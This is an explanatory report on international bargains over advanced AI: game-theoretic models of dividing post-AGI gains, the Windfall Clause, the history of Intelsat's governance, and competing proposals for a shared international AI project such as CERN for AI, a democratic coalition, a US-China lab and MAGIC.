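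With this much danger, it hardly matters whether the countries sign before or after a leader emerges. Forethought's claim that such deals happen early or never applies to insurance against losing the race, but much less to protection against a disaster that would also hurt the winner. For that protection, the countries have to slow down or work more safely as well as promise to share the proceeds, and the leader has to believe in the danger. An American government that puts the risk of ruin at zero will count only the original surplus of 6,016.

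### Holding the winner to the deal

Suppose the two countries agree on an even split and the race goes on. Each now expects 5,000 units. Once a country's chance of winning passes about 92.5 percent, it values the race at more than 5,000 units and would rather break the deal. Both governments can foresee when they sign that one country will reach that point if the race continues until somebody wins.

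Shared danger helps here too. With a 20 percent chance of ruin, even a country that was otherwise sure to win would value the race at only 1,585 units and would rather keep its 5,000. But the temptation returns once the winner has a powerful system that it knows is safe.

In a comment on Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a short version of the paper, one reader points out that powerful parties have often broken their deals. Forethought accepts that sanctions and a damaged reputation would not deter a state that was about to overpower everyone else.

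An unreliable promise can still be worth having. If the two countries are equally likely to win and there is an even chance that the winner will honour an equal split, the deal is worth 707 units to each country, compared with 100 for the race alone. These values hold only if neither country gives up anything for the promise. A country that slowed its own research in return for a share it might never receive could end up worse off than if it had refused the deal.

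Forethought suggests several ways to make the promise more reliable. The powers could grow in step, punish small breaches, and each leave the other some way of disabling its systems. The last measure would make a breakaway harder, much as the ABM Treaty's limits on missile defences kept both superpowers exposed to retaliation. These safeguards could fail if a country secretly built what it needed to break away.

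The countries could also negotiate in stages. A first agreement might cover only the resources they expect to use within 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate again near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would prove. But an expiry date gives each side a reason to race for a strong position at the next negotiation. If one country is far ahead by then, the new terms will reflect its strength, and the other will have lost much of the insurance it wanted.

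AI systems could also enforce the deal. Each country could put an AI system in charge of retaliation and design it to respond in proportion to any breach, even when its leaders would prefer to back down. A country could also install a system that would damage the country's own assets if it broke the agreement. Verification would still be a problem, because the rival would have to inspect these systems and be satisfied that they would work as promised.

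The most ambitious of these ideas is a jointly built military force, run by AI and strong enough to deter either country from breaking the deal. Whoever captured such a force could rule both countries, so Forethought hopes that the AI systems in control could be made tamper-proof and that both countries could check their motives. That would require far more confidence in AI than developers can offer today. The countries might instead become dependent on each other by merging some government functions, as European states did with trade policy and currency, or by developing frontier AI together.

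The need to sign early makes enforcement harder. Several of these tools require advanced AI, but under the argument from uncertainty, governments should make a deal before anyone knows who will lead in it. They would have to rely on tools that nobody had tested, and some might not exist until one country was already ahead. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some combination would work, though it concedes that the people in charge may find the arrangement too strange.

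### Signing away too much too soon

Even a deal that both sides kept might be a mistake. Forethought worries that people may later see that they reasoned badly when they signed, either because they didn't understand what future resources could do or because their values were confused in ways that later reflection would correct. This regret is deeper than regret at having lost out. A homeowner whose house never burns down has lost money on insurance but has no reason to think buying it was foolish.

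Its example is Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling through hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little. A small group of insiders ended up with much of the wealth. A government that divided the future with a rival could make a similar mistake for its whole population, including people not yet born.

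But leaving the matter open can also lead to a permanent settlement. If one power wins outright, its rulers can impose their own values and leave no one a way to escape them. If two powers survive, people could at least compare different ways of living, and the powers could trade over what each cares about most. Forethought also expects terms agreed under uncertainty to reflect mutual benefit more than bargaining power. These points favour guaranteeing each side a share early, but they don't require governments to divide everything in advance.

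Forethought suggests several safeguards, designed mainly for deals between individuals. One would cancel an agreement if a later AI system judged that it was plainly unwise when the parties made it. This safeguard could be dangerous between great powers, because the country that had pulled ahead would have a strong incentive to call the deal unwise and to choose an AI judge that agreed.

A cap on how much anyone can commit looks more promising. Forethought gives 10 percent as an example for individuals. Suppose a similar cap applied to the two powers in its model, so that the winner kept 9,000 units and owed the loser only 1,000. At even odds, each country would value this arrangement as much as a sure 3,000 units, compared with 100 for the race alone and 5,000 for an even split. If the winner owed only 1 percent, the arrangement would still be worth 995 units. These figures again depend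 on the logarithmic scale, on which escaping near-total loss matters much more than getting an equal share.

A smaller share also makes cheating less tempting. The winner would gain 1,000 units by breaking a deal that gave the loser a tenth, compared with 5,000 by breaking an even split. And both countries would leave most of the future unassigned until they understood it better.

### Earlier versions of the idea

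Bostrom's *Superintelligence* argued for early collaboration more than a decade ago. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary, the parties should start while they don't know who will benefit most, but this is hard because few people yet recognise the project as important. Bostrom proposed starting with a "common good principle", under which people would develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. One member of the reading group objected that everyone would support this beforehand, but a party that gained an advantage would be unlikely to share it.

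Bostrom and colleagues later connected the idea to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their place in it. They argue that most parties should welcome a scheme that redistributes some of the gains from advanced AI, because nobody is sure who will create it, or when or where. If the gains are enormous, an extremely rich state could transform life elsewhere with 0.1 percent of its GDP, so the most important thing is that it gives something. But they warn that agreements may weaken when technology and society are changing very fast.

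*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), the most detailed early scheme, is designed for companies. It proposes that AI firms make a binding promise, before they have a serious prospect of extremely large profits, to donate part of any they earn. In its illustrative schedule, a firm owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent on profits between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on profits above that. A firm that earned $5 trillion in 2060, about 1.8 percent of projected world output, would owe $488 billion.

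Firms would sign for different reasons than the powers in the two-power model. O'Keefe and colleagues expect the promise to cost a firm little, since such profits are unlikely, and to earn the firm goodwill among employees, customers and governments. They also think people will negotiate better terms while economic circumstances are "calm" than after some have become much richer and others resentful. The money would go to the public, not to losing firms. Ordinary contract law would apply to the promise, whereas two great powers cannot rely on such law.

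Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, asked what the clause would do to a dangerous race. In their model, safety precautions slow a firm down, and the safety level of the winner equals the chance of avoiding disaster. When firms know each other's capabilities, the winner chooses a safety level of

s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. Here Δ is the winner's lead in capability over the second firm, and e measures how bad a firm considers a rival's victory, from 0 (no worse than winning itself) to 1 (as bad as disaster). With a lead of 0.2 and an e of 0.5, the winner's safety is 0.4, so disaster has a 60 percent chance. A windfall clause gives the firms less to fight over, which works like a reduction in e. If it halves e, safety doubles to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20 percent.

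The firms must still prefer the clause to keeping their profits. In the basic case, two firms don't know which of them is ahead, and both gain from pledging the entire windfall if they consider the donations no more than about 40 percent as bad as disaster. Once they know their capabilities, they can find a clause that ensures full safety even if they consider the donations 50 percent as bad, and sometimes more. Bova and colleagues therefore conclude that a late clause is often easier to agree on than an early one. The exceptions are mostly very dangerous races, in which firms have strong reasons to sign either way.

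This fits the earlier result for a race with a 20 percent chance of disaster. A leader can gain from a late agreement because disaster would destroy its winnings too. Bova and colleagues still advise against waiting, because a clause takes time to set up and safety research may need to start early.

They also find that firms would rarely want to quit an early clause after learning who is ahead, and they take this as evidence that the promise is credible. But the finding covers only firms that are still racing and still face disaster, not a firm that has already won safely and now has to hand over the money. They acknowledge that such a firm might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. In the model, a leader also gains nothing from signing a late clause if its lead is large enough to make it completely safe without one.

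## Intelsat, a shared project founded by the leading state

A country that is ahead in a new technology sometimes chooses to share control of it. In August 1964 the United States and a group of its allies founded Intelsat to own and run a single global network of communications satellites. These satellites relay telephone calls and television between continents, and at the time only the United States had built and launched any. The founders agreed on interim rules that left the Americans in charge, and they promised to negotiate permanent ones within a few years. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes Intelsat as the model for a shared AI project.

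### Why the leader wanted partners

The idea for Intelsat came out of the Cold War, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Hadshar, 2025). In April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union put the first man in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how to win the space race. They recommended a Moon landing and a global satellite system, and he accepted both. American officials hoped that satellites would spread American culture in developing countries and help keep them from becoming communist. The telephone company AT&T was already planning satellites, but officials expected it to serve mainly the busy routes between the United States and Europe. In 1962 Congress therefore created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company under government supervision, to build a global system with other countries.

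Washington needed other governments' cooperation, not their money. Pelton (2025), who worked for both COMSAT and Intelsat, reports in *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry* that COMSAT had $200 million in capital. The founders later estimated that the whole system would cost the same amount. But an American satellite could not connect a call to France without a ground station there, which required French consent. Governments also had to reserve radio frequencies for satellites through an international body in which each country had one vote.

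The Europeans had a poor outside option. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964) estimated that they were several years from launching a communications satellite on their own rockets and many years from competing with the American system. Hadshar reports that the Europeans considered threatening to build a rival network but realised that they lacked the technology. They could still bargain as a group, however. When the United States proposed separate talks with each country in March 1964, they replied that they were "determined to negotiate in common", and they got their way.

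American officials wrote in the position paper that US bargaining power "may well be at its peak during the early years of the system". They also predicted that, in return for letting COMSAT run the first satellites, the Europeans would want an assurance that the United States would not dominate the system permanently.

### American control under the interim rules

The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) contains the full text of the 1964 deal. The deal gave each founder a quota that determined its share of the costs, ownership and votes. The United States had 61 percent, Britain 8.4 percent, and France and West Germany 6.1 percent each. The American share of the estimated $200 million cost was $122 million, and everyone else's was $78 million. The negotiators based the quotas on forecasts of international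 telephone traffic, but they also counted very long domestic calls, such as those between the mainland and Hawaii, which raised the American share.

Members paid for the satellite capacity they used. Those charges repaid investors' capital, plus a return, in proportion to their quotas. A country that invested heavily but made few calls could therefore earn money from the system.

When new members joined, the existing members' quotas shrank in proportion, but the newcomers' initial quotas could total no more than 17 percent. New members could therefore push the American quota no lower than 61 × 0.83, or 50.6 percent. Routine questions needed only a simple majority of votes, so the United States could always win them alone, although it needed some other members present to hold a meeting.

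Fourteen kinds of decision needed wider support, including the choice of satellites, the main budgets, the charges for use and the largest contracts. Members in favour had to hold at least 12.5 more votes than the largest member had by itself. At the start, that meant

61 + 12.5 = 73.5 votes out of 100

The other members had only 39 votes between them, so nothing on the list could pass without the United States. But the Americans also needed some European support, because Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 votes in total.

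But if the members were still deadlocked after 60 days, the extra support required for some decisions about the first satellites fell from 12.5 votes to 8.5. Canada, Australia and Japan, which Washington had insisted on including in the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe, together had exactly enough votes to meet the lower requirement. So at first a united Europe could delay such a decision but not stop it. Once new members had reduced the three countries' quotas, the Americans needed at least one more supporter.

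The members agreed unanimously on most questions, according to Hadshar, though some debates were heated. Pelton describes one debate about a satellite that NASA wanted for communicating with ships during its space missions. The Swiss representative objected that building it would delay a much larger satellite that more European countries could use. The committee's chairman, who was also a vice-president of COMSAT, persuaded the members to build NASA's satellite first.

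COMSAT also managed the system day to day, and it had ordered the first satellite from an American company, Hughes Aircraft, before the partners signed. Later contracts were supposed to go to the bidder offering the best equipment at the best price. If several bids were equally good, COMSAT and the committee had to try to spread the work among member countries roughly in proportion to their quotas. This tie-breaking rule did little for countries whose companies could not yet match the American bids. Hughes, TRW and Ford Aerospace built many of the satellites, while European companies won contracts for components and ground stations.

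The partners did get access to technology. Any member could build equipment for the system using inventions that came directly from Intelsat's contracts, without paying royalties. The founders made an exception for launch rockets, which could also carry nuclear warheads.

### What each side gained

Hughes's satellite, Early Bird, went into orbit in April 1965 and could carry 240 telephone circuits across the Atlantic. Intelsat reached every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. Membership grew from 11 countries in 1964 to 65 in 1969, according to *Intelsat Conference Public Relations, 1969* (1969). The annual charge for a circuit fell from $64,000 at the start to $10,000 by the early 1980s, unadjusted for inflation. Many national telephone monopolies kept the savings instead of passing them on to callers.

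The United States got the single global system it wanted and had the main say over the early technical choices. Its partners shared the cost, connected their telephone networks to the system and made it look like more than an American venture. In return, they got service, part ownership and some influence years before they could have built anything comparable. They accepted American control partly because the treaty set a date for reconsidering it.

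### The promised renegotiation

Intelsat's governing committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the United States then had three months to call a conference. The treaty required that every member have a chance to help set general policy, and it protected the money members had already invested. It did not specify new voting shares.

The United States called the conference on time, and it opened in February 1969. The members had hoped to have new rules in force by January 1970, but the talks did not end until May 1971, after Japan and Australia had proposed a compromise. The new rules took effect in February 1973. The interim rules stayed in force until then, which prolonged American control by three years. If Washington had wanted to escape its promise, it could have let the talks drag on.

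The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) changed nearly every part of the original bargain.

| | Interim rules (1964) | Permanent rules (1971) |
|---|---|---|
| American ownership | 61 percent at the start, with a floor of 50.6 percent as new members joined | Equal to the American share of all use |
| American votes | Equal to ownership | Based on use, but no more than 40 percent on the governing board |
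| Support needed for important decisions | American votes plus 12.5, or sometimes 8.5 | At least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three governors regardless of votes |
| Management | COMSAT | COMSAT until 1979, then Intelsat's own staff |
| Contracts | Best bid, with equally good bids shared out by quota | Best bid in an open international tender, with ties decided so as to encourage competition |
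| Separate international satellite systems | Ruled out | Possible after consultation |

Under the new rules, the United States could no longer block a decision by itself. Even with 40 percent of the votes, it needed three other governors to join it, because all but three of the governors could pass a measure regardless of their combined share of the votes. On a board of 20, for example, 17 governors could overrule the United States. Governments also gained an assembly in which each had one vote, although it dealt mainly with general policy and on many subjects could only make recommendations.

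Washington did not get everything it asked for. Hadshar reports that it wanted to keep the ban on regional systems, but the new agreement let members build other systems, even as it repeated the goal of a single global one. Members first had to consult Intelsat, which could assess the technical and economic harm and recommend against a project but not forbid it.

The United States kept its word, but it may have had other reasons to compromise. Its partners' alternatives were improving, as everyone had expected. In 1967 France and West Germany agreed to build a communications satellite, Symphonie. They still depended on American rockets, and according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, the project's directors asked NASA in 1968 to launch two of the satellites. Europe could not yet replace Intelsat, but it would have had more reason to try if the United States had refused to share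 control. The Americans also kept Intelsat's headquarters in Washington and secured COMSAT another six years as manager.

### The rival stayed out

In February 1963, the United States first invited the Soviet Union to discuss a joint system, and the Soviets accepted a year later. The State Department's legal adviser, Abram Chayes, then recommended delaying the talks until June 1964. By then, he wrote in a State Department memorandum, the talks with Europe should have gone far enough that "the risks of Soviet participation would be minimal." In other words, he wanted to settle the main terms with American allies before discussing them with the Soviet Union.

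At the June meeting in Geneva, the Soviet delegates questioned why the United States should have a majority based on telephone traffic. They also complained that the committee could set harsh terms for countries that joined later. The Americans answered that the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the most influence in the early years. If the Soviet Union had joined under the treaty that emerged two months later, it could have had at most 17 percent of the votes, and only if no other new member took any of that share.

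The Soviet Union never joined Intelsat, and in 1971 it founded a rival organisation, Intersputnik. Hadshar notes that the Soviet Union had little need of an international system because most of its long-distance communications were domestic. Intersputnik remained small, so the United States lost little by going ahead without its main rival. It would lose much more by doing so if the agreement were meant to stop a rival from building something dangerous.

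The satellites' military uses nearly spoiled the negotiations, even though the satellites were not weapons. The Defense Department wanted to share the system, and one plan would have reserved half the capacity for it. Sweden and Austria reportedly refused to take part on those terms. President Johnson's telecommunications adviser warned that the plan made American talk of a peaceful system look hypocritical. The interim treaty kept rocket technology out of the exchange, and the armed forces eventually built separate satellites. Members of a shared AI project would find it harder to separate civilian from military technology, because the same model could serve both purposes.

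In the 1960s the United States could build Intelsat's satellites without foreign technology, but its AI companies now rely on chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines. Hadshar expects this dependence to give allies more bargaining power than the Europeans had, which could make a shared project more attractive to Washington but slow the negotiations.

Intelsat's monopoly did not last. In the 1980s the Reagan administration supported American companies that wanted to launch competing satellites for business customers. The 1971 agreement allowed separate systems, but this support reversed the American policy of the 1960s. Fibre-optic cables then took much of Intelsat's telephone traffic, and the end of the Cold War removed one of Washington's main reasons for supporting it. Its members privatised it in 2001, and SES, a satellite company based in Luxembourg, bought it in July 2025. Intelsat had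 achieved its original purpose long before then, but an organisation that had to keep a dangerous technology under control could not safely dissolve when its leading member lost interest.

### An early deal from a position of strength

Intelsat was mainly a case of bargaining from a lead. The United States knew it was ahead, used its advantage to obtain a majority, and put off its rival until the main terms were nearly settled. But the case resembles early bargaining in that the United States made an offer without waiting to extend its lead. Congress committed the country to a joint system in 1962, and the partners signed before the first commercial satellite was in orbit.

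The two sides could agree because they cared about different periods. The Americans most wanted control in the first few years, when they would choose the type of satellite and could win a quick success against the Soviet Union. The Europeans could tolerate that because they expected to be stronger when the terms were renegotiated. In Powell's theory of bargaining, a deal is dangerous when the stronger party later becomes stronger still. In satellites the weaker parties were catching up, so the promise to renegotiate became easier to enforce over time. If AI widened the leader's advantage instead, its partners would have less power to hold it to such a promise when the new talks were due.

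## Proposals for a shared international AI project

Several writers want governments to develop advanced AI together, much as Intelsat's members ran a satellite network. They often call the idea a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory that European countries founded in 1954. CERN's member states pool money for machines too expensive for any one country, and each has one vote on its council, according to Chatham House, a London think tank. CERN does basic science, so its members have little reason to fear that others will use the results against them. The designers of an AI project can't assume that, and have to decide who controls the technology and who may use it.

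Proposals for a shared international AI project differ widely on basic questions. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, lists some of them, such as which countries take part, how they make decisions and whether the project replaces private developers or works beside them. Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, supports the idea but thinks the main obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan.

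### Four plans with one name

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wants a laboratory that would help Europe catch up. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* proposes starting with the countries of the European Union and the European Economic Area, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The laboratory would study how to make AI reliable, build large systems from the most promising research and license them to companies. CFG wants it to be able to work at the frontier eventually, but not from the start. Government representatives would set the strategy, and the staff would choose and run the projects.

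Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes an Intelsat-style coalition of democracies. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founding countries, so the United States would need the support of at least five of the other eight.

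The rule requiring the founders' separate consent matters because the United States could reach two-thirds of the votes by itself. Companies could buy some of the 23 percent of shares that Forethought sets aside for later investors, but the shares they bought would carry no votes. If companies bought all of them, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 percent. Forethought's draft treaty, however, mentions only the two-thirds vote.

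The other founders would also have physical safeguards. They would host half of the computing power, and the leaders of every founding country could shut down the data centres. If the technology allows, each founder would hold one part of the encrypted model, and decrypting the model would require the consent of two-thirds of the founders. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an allied project with fewer constraints on the US government. Belfield thinks the US government would probably make the decisions after consulting its partners, who could complain or leave.

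*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the United States and China merge a leading AI company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A trained model is software and costs almost nothing to copy, so if the leader shared its best model, the other country would catch up at once and neither could dominate. But either country might share an old model and secretly keep a better one. Goldstein and Salib think a joint laboratory solves this problem as long as it stays the best in the world, because a country using its models then knows it is at the frontier. However, researchers could take what they learned there to a secret national project, which would then need to improve on the joint model only slightly to take the lead.

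The most sweeping plan is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, October 2023), which proposed a single secure institution with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other training runs above a threshold, which the paper suggested setting at 10²⁴ computing operations. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4 had already used about 20 times that amount. *Taking control* (2023) paired the institution with a global cap on compute, so that the institution could study dangerous systems without racing anyone. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether governments would agree to any of this.

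| Plan | Members | Votes | Funding | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European laboratory (CFG) | EU and EEA countries, Britain, Switzerland and Canada; partial members later | Board of government representatives; supermajority for strategic decisions, with the threshold still open | €30–35 billion over three years, mostly from the EU, governments and companies | Full members can use the most sensitive models; partial members can join only less sensitive work |
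| Coalition of democracies (Forethought) | US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea; others can buy shares | US 52 percent; other founders 15 percent in total | Members invest in proportion to their shares | Members share profits and can buy advanced chips; cooperative non-members get restricted use of the models and some shares |
| Joint laboratory (Goldstein and Salib) | US and China | No rule given | Both governments direct their AI investment to it | Each country gets its own version of the same model and about half of the compute for running it |
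| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Open to every country | No rule given | Members contribute; no budget given | All members share the benefits; only vetted researchers see the most advanced work |

### What each country would gain by joining

A country's decision to join a shared project depends on how well it would do without joining, which will change if the United States pulls further ahead. The table compares how countries would do outside the project now and after the United States extends its lead. It covers the United States, its closest rival and two economies that are well behind.

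| | Outside the project now | Membership now | Outside after the US pulls ahead | Membership after the US pulls ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Good, because it leads; but the lead is short and depends on foreign suppliers | Secures chips and shares costs, in return for some control | Better, because rivals are less likely to catch up | Worth less, unless suppliers or shared dangers still worry it |
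| China | Tolerable, because it can hope to catch up | Very attractive with equal shares; unattractive as a minority investor that must stop its own frontier work | Worse if the lead lasts, which makes sabotage more tempting | More attractive on any given terms, but the US will offer worse ones |
| European Union | Tolerable, because it can buy American models | Some real influence, because chip production needs Dutch machines | Worse if the US restricts access to its models | Good terms only if the US still needs European suppliers |
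| India | Tolerable, because it can buy access and use open models | Gains access and gives up little, because it has no frontier project to stop | Worse, because it has little to withhold from the leader | Probably still worth accepting, on terms that others set |

Belfield and Forethought both think the United States should want partners for their money, talent and chip factories. The case for sharing costs looks weak while American companies are willing to pay, and CFG reports that Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. The supply chain gives the allies more influence. Forethought suggests they could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or sell it to China. But Japan and South Korea rely on American protection against China, and Belfield doubts that they could replace that protection. He describes an allied project without the United States as very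 much a second-best choice.

Forethought answers that the threats need not be especially credible, because its plan leaves the United States in control of most decisions. It also expects allies to act more boldly if they think superintelligence is close. At present they would risk a serious quarrel over a technology they may consider no more important than electricity. If they feared losing all their power, they might do things that now look far-fetched. The United States could therefore face more pressure to share as its lead grows, at least until it can make the necessary chips at home. Shared danger would also give it a reason to join even if it were far ahead, as in the modified version of Forethought's two-power model.

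China's incentives depend on the plan. As a later investor in Forethought's coalition, it would have to accept an American majority and stop its own largest training runs unless the project approved them. It would not be one of the founders, who must consent to major decisions. A joint laboratory would offer China far more. The Institute for Progress estimates that American developers have ten times as much compute as Chinese developers, which would be 91 percent of the two countries' total. An equal split would leave the Americans with half of the compute used for running models. Beijing would have good reason to accept this today, and Washington would have little. If the lead grows, Beijing might settle for less than half, but Washington will also feel less need to offer anything.

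The European Union is far from the frontier of AI but has some leverage, because advanced chip factories depend on the Dutch company ASML. Forethought's proposal would make the Netherlands and Germany founding members and let the EU as a whole join later. If those two countries accepted, the EU would lose much of its leverage. Forethought recommends that the other democracies form a coalition before they approach the United States, as the Europeans did over Intelsat.

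India would give up little by joining but would have little influence over the terms. Forethought's proposal reserves 10 percent of the shares for countries that refrain from unauthorised frontier training. Half of these would be split equally among those countries and half by population. India has about 18 percent of the world's people, so it would receive roughly 0.9 percent of the total if every country qualified. On annual profits of $1 trillion, that would come to about $9 billion, or $6 per Indian. India could buy more shares, but a promise of continued access to the models would probably be worth more than the dividend. Waiting is a poor strategy for a country like India, which has no prospect of joining later from a stronger position.

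### Sharing discoveries so that a rival stops racing

A leader could also try to end a race without giving its rival any votes. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), models a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard stops doing research.

Two countries each hold a stock of AI discoveries. In every period, each decides whether to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. Research produces a discovery with probability ν and causes an accident with probability φ. An accident lowers both countries' payoffs by λ. Each advance at the frontier has a probability θ of producing transformative AI, which ends the race. From then on, the winner gains τ in every period and the other country loses κ.

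A discovery is worth α per period to a country that has it alone, and α/2 per period to each country once both have it. Sharing a discovery therefore lowers the leader's payoff by α/2 per period and raises the laggard's by the same amount.

Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it discovers something, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between the two countries stays constant. It doesn't have to share after the final breakthrough. If the leader fails to share or the laggard resumes research, the bargain ends for good and the two race whenever racing is worthwhile. The leader is guaranteed to win, and the laggard gets knowledge without paying for research. Both face fewer accidents because only one country is trying out new technology.

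Whether the two countries accept the bargain depends on how far the laggard is behind. Stafford and Trager give an example with particular parameter values. If the laggard is one discovery behind, it prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. If it is two behind, both countries accept the bargain. If it is three or more behind, the leader prefers to race because the laggard is unlikely to catch up. Stafford and Trager call this pattern the Goldilocks effect.

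Surprisingly, the bargain becomes harder if losing the race matters less. When they reduce κ from 4 to 1, the leader refuses to share at any gap. Some further arithmetic with their numbers helps to explain why. The present value of what the leader gives up by sharing one discovery is

(α/2) × δ/(1 − δ) = 0.45 × 19 ≈ 8.6

The difference between winning and losing is τ + κ per period, which has a present value of 95 when κ is 4 but only 38 when κ is 1. A leader therefore has less reason to give something up to guarantee victory when κ is lower.

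The Goldilocks effect also requires that discoveries come often, that each is unlikely to be the final one, and that ordinary discoveries are valuable but not too valuable. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up even if the leader shares nothing, which favours gaining a lead first. No gap will prevent a race if they are worth a great deal compared with the harm from accidents. Ordinary AI is already useful enough to give a distant competitor good reasons to keep working on it, so the United States probably can't count on China to give up. But Stafford and Trager don't estimate these values for real countries, and nobody can say whether an eight-month lead corresponds to one discovery in the model or five.

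The leader could offer the laggard money instead of sharing knowledge, but this sometimes fails where sharing would work. A laggard that takes a single large payment can resume racing afterward. If the payments are regular, the leader keeps advancing while the laggard stands still, until the laggard is too far behind to threaten anyone and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because the laggard stays close enough to start racing again.

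Stafford and Trager treat permission to use a model, without learning how it works, as another form of compensation. Forethought's proposal would offer non-members mainly this kind of access. A country that stopped frontier research in return for access could lose the ability to resume that research, and with it the means of making the coalition keep its promises.

The bargain can hold without perfect monitoring. In one extension of the model, the laggard can do research in secret, but for some parameter values it still prefers to keep the bargain because cheating is expensive and an accident would expose it. In another, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader hands over one discovery at fixed intervals. This can also work, although the laggard may mistake a run of bad luck for cheating and end the deal.

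Stafford and Trager, like Aschenbrenner, use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their historical example. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed by the end of 1966 to ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology. Many countries without the bomb objected, and the superpowers added promises to share civilian nuclear technology. Some of the objectors could have built weapons within a few years, which gave them leverage. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that the scholar Dane Swango denies that the treaty was such a bargain and argues that Washington had not committed to helping the countries that signed.

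The model requires a large concession from the laggard, which must accept that its rival will get transformative AI first. That may suit a middle-sized country under American protection, but it is the outcome China fears. The model also leaves out sabotage and war, and a desperate laggard might try either. The leader can sell only knowledge that the laggard couldn't get otherwise, so Washington has less to trade if Chinese companies can learn older American methods from published papers or by distilling American models.

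### Control, secrecy and late starts

The most obvious objection to a shared project is that the leader has no reason to dilute its control. Forethought's plan addresses this by requiring very little of the leader, but a project that the United States dominates would also do less to restrain the United States. The main protections would be the founders' consent to major decisions and their power to shut down data centres, but Washington would be most likely to remove these terms.

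Belfield argues that even a consultative role for allies would serve American interests. A president would find it hard to prepare a surprise attack through a project that involved several governments and companies, so China would have less reason to strike first. This argument is most persuasive if the allies know what the project is doing, because their membership would not reassure China if Washington could easily hide its plans from them.

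More members would also mean more people who could leak secrets. Klaus Fuchs, one of the most damaging Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project, was a British citizen. Belfield replies that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and that American agencies could guard the data centres. He also notes that in 2024 no leading AI company could reliably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees from stealing its models. A government project with foreign members might therefore be more secure than the companies it replaced.

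The coalition Brundage proposes would develop secure chips and data centres first, then work on safety, and pool its most advanced research only after that. He would divide technical secrets among teams so that one leaker could not reveal them all, though he worries that too much secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to trust the project. Goldstein and Salib see leaks between American and Chinese researchers as an advantage, because they want both countries to advance together. Their project would still need to keep the model from terrorists and other governments.

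A new laboratory might start too late. Chatham House warns that a laboratory doing only safety research would depend on private companies for access to the best models. CFG thinks a newcomer still has a chance, citing DeepSeek's success with relatively few resources. CFG's budget includes €25 billion for data centres, which would buy and connect about 300,000 advanced chips at the early 2025 price it gives. OpenAI was building clusters of more than 100,000 at that time. But AI chips last only about four years, and Microsoft would spend roughly nine times that budget in three years at its 2025 rate. The proposed laboratory could do valuable research with that money, but it would struggle to stay at the frontier.

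This objection applies less to plans that use existing developers. Under Forethought's plan, the project would hire one or more leading companies and pay for training runs three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Goldstein and Salib propose merging two of them. Both plans need the companies' cooperation, and both would speed up AI development at first. Forethought accepts the speed-up in return for a lead that could later give the project time to work on safety.

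Some advocates of regulation prefer an inspection agency, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, to a shared laboratory. A laboratory would not stop other developers unless governments also restricted them, whereas inspectors could check every large data centre. Hausenloy and colleagues reply that testing finished systems is not enough, because a system might become dangerous during training. But an agency could start earlier, as in Belfield's proposal for approval before large training runs and tests throughout them.

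Goldstein and Salib's case against disarmament also suggests that an agency that only enforced limits would offer the two countries too little, since neither will give up AI's medical and economic benefits. Belfield's proposed agency would spread those benefits as well as inspect, and Stafford and Trager suggest one that would share knowledge in return for restraint. Forethought's coalition and MAGIC would both need inspections to make sure that nobody was training forbidden models elsewhere. An agency could be useful even without a shared laboratory, and a laboratory with exclusive rights would need something like one, so even governments that eventually want a joint project have good reason to set up inspections first.

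### What governments have funded

By late 2026 European governments had funded parts of the catch-up plan, but on a much smaller scale than CFG proposed. The closest match is a planned European Future AI Lab. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, European countries and private companies will start it with a little over €1 billion, about 3 percent of CFG's proposed three-year budget, and expect it to open in the second quarter of 2027.

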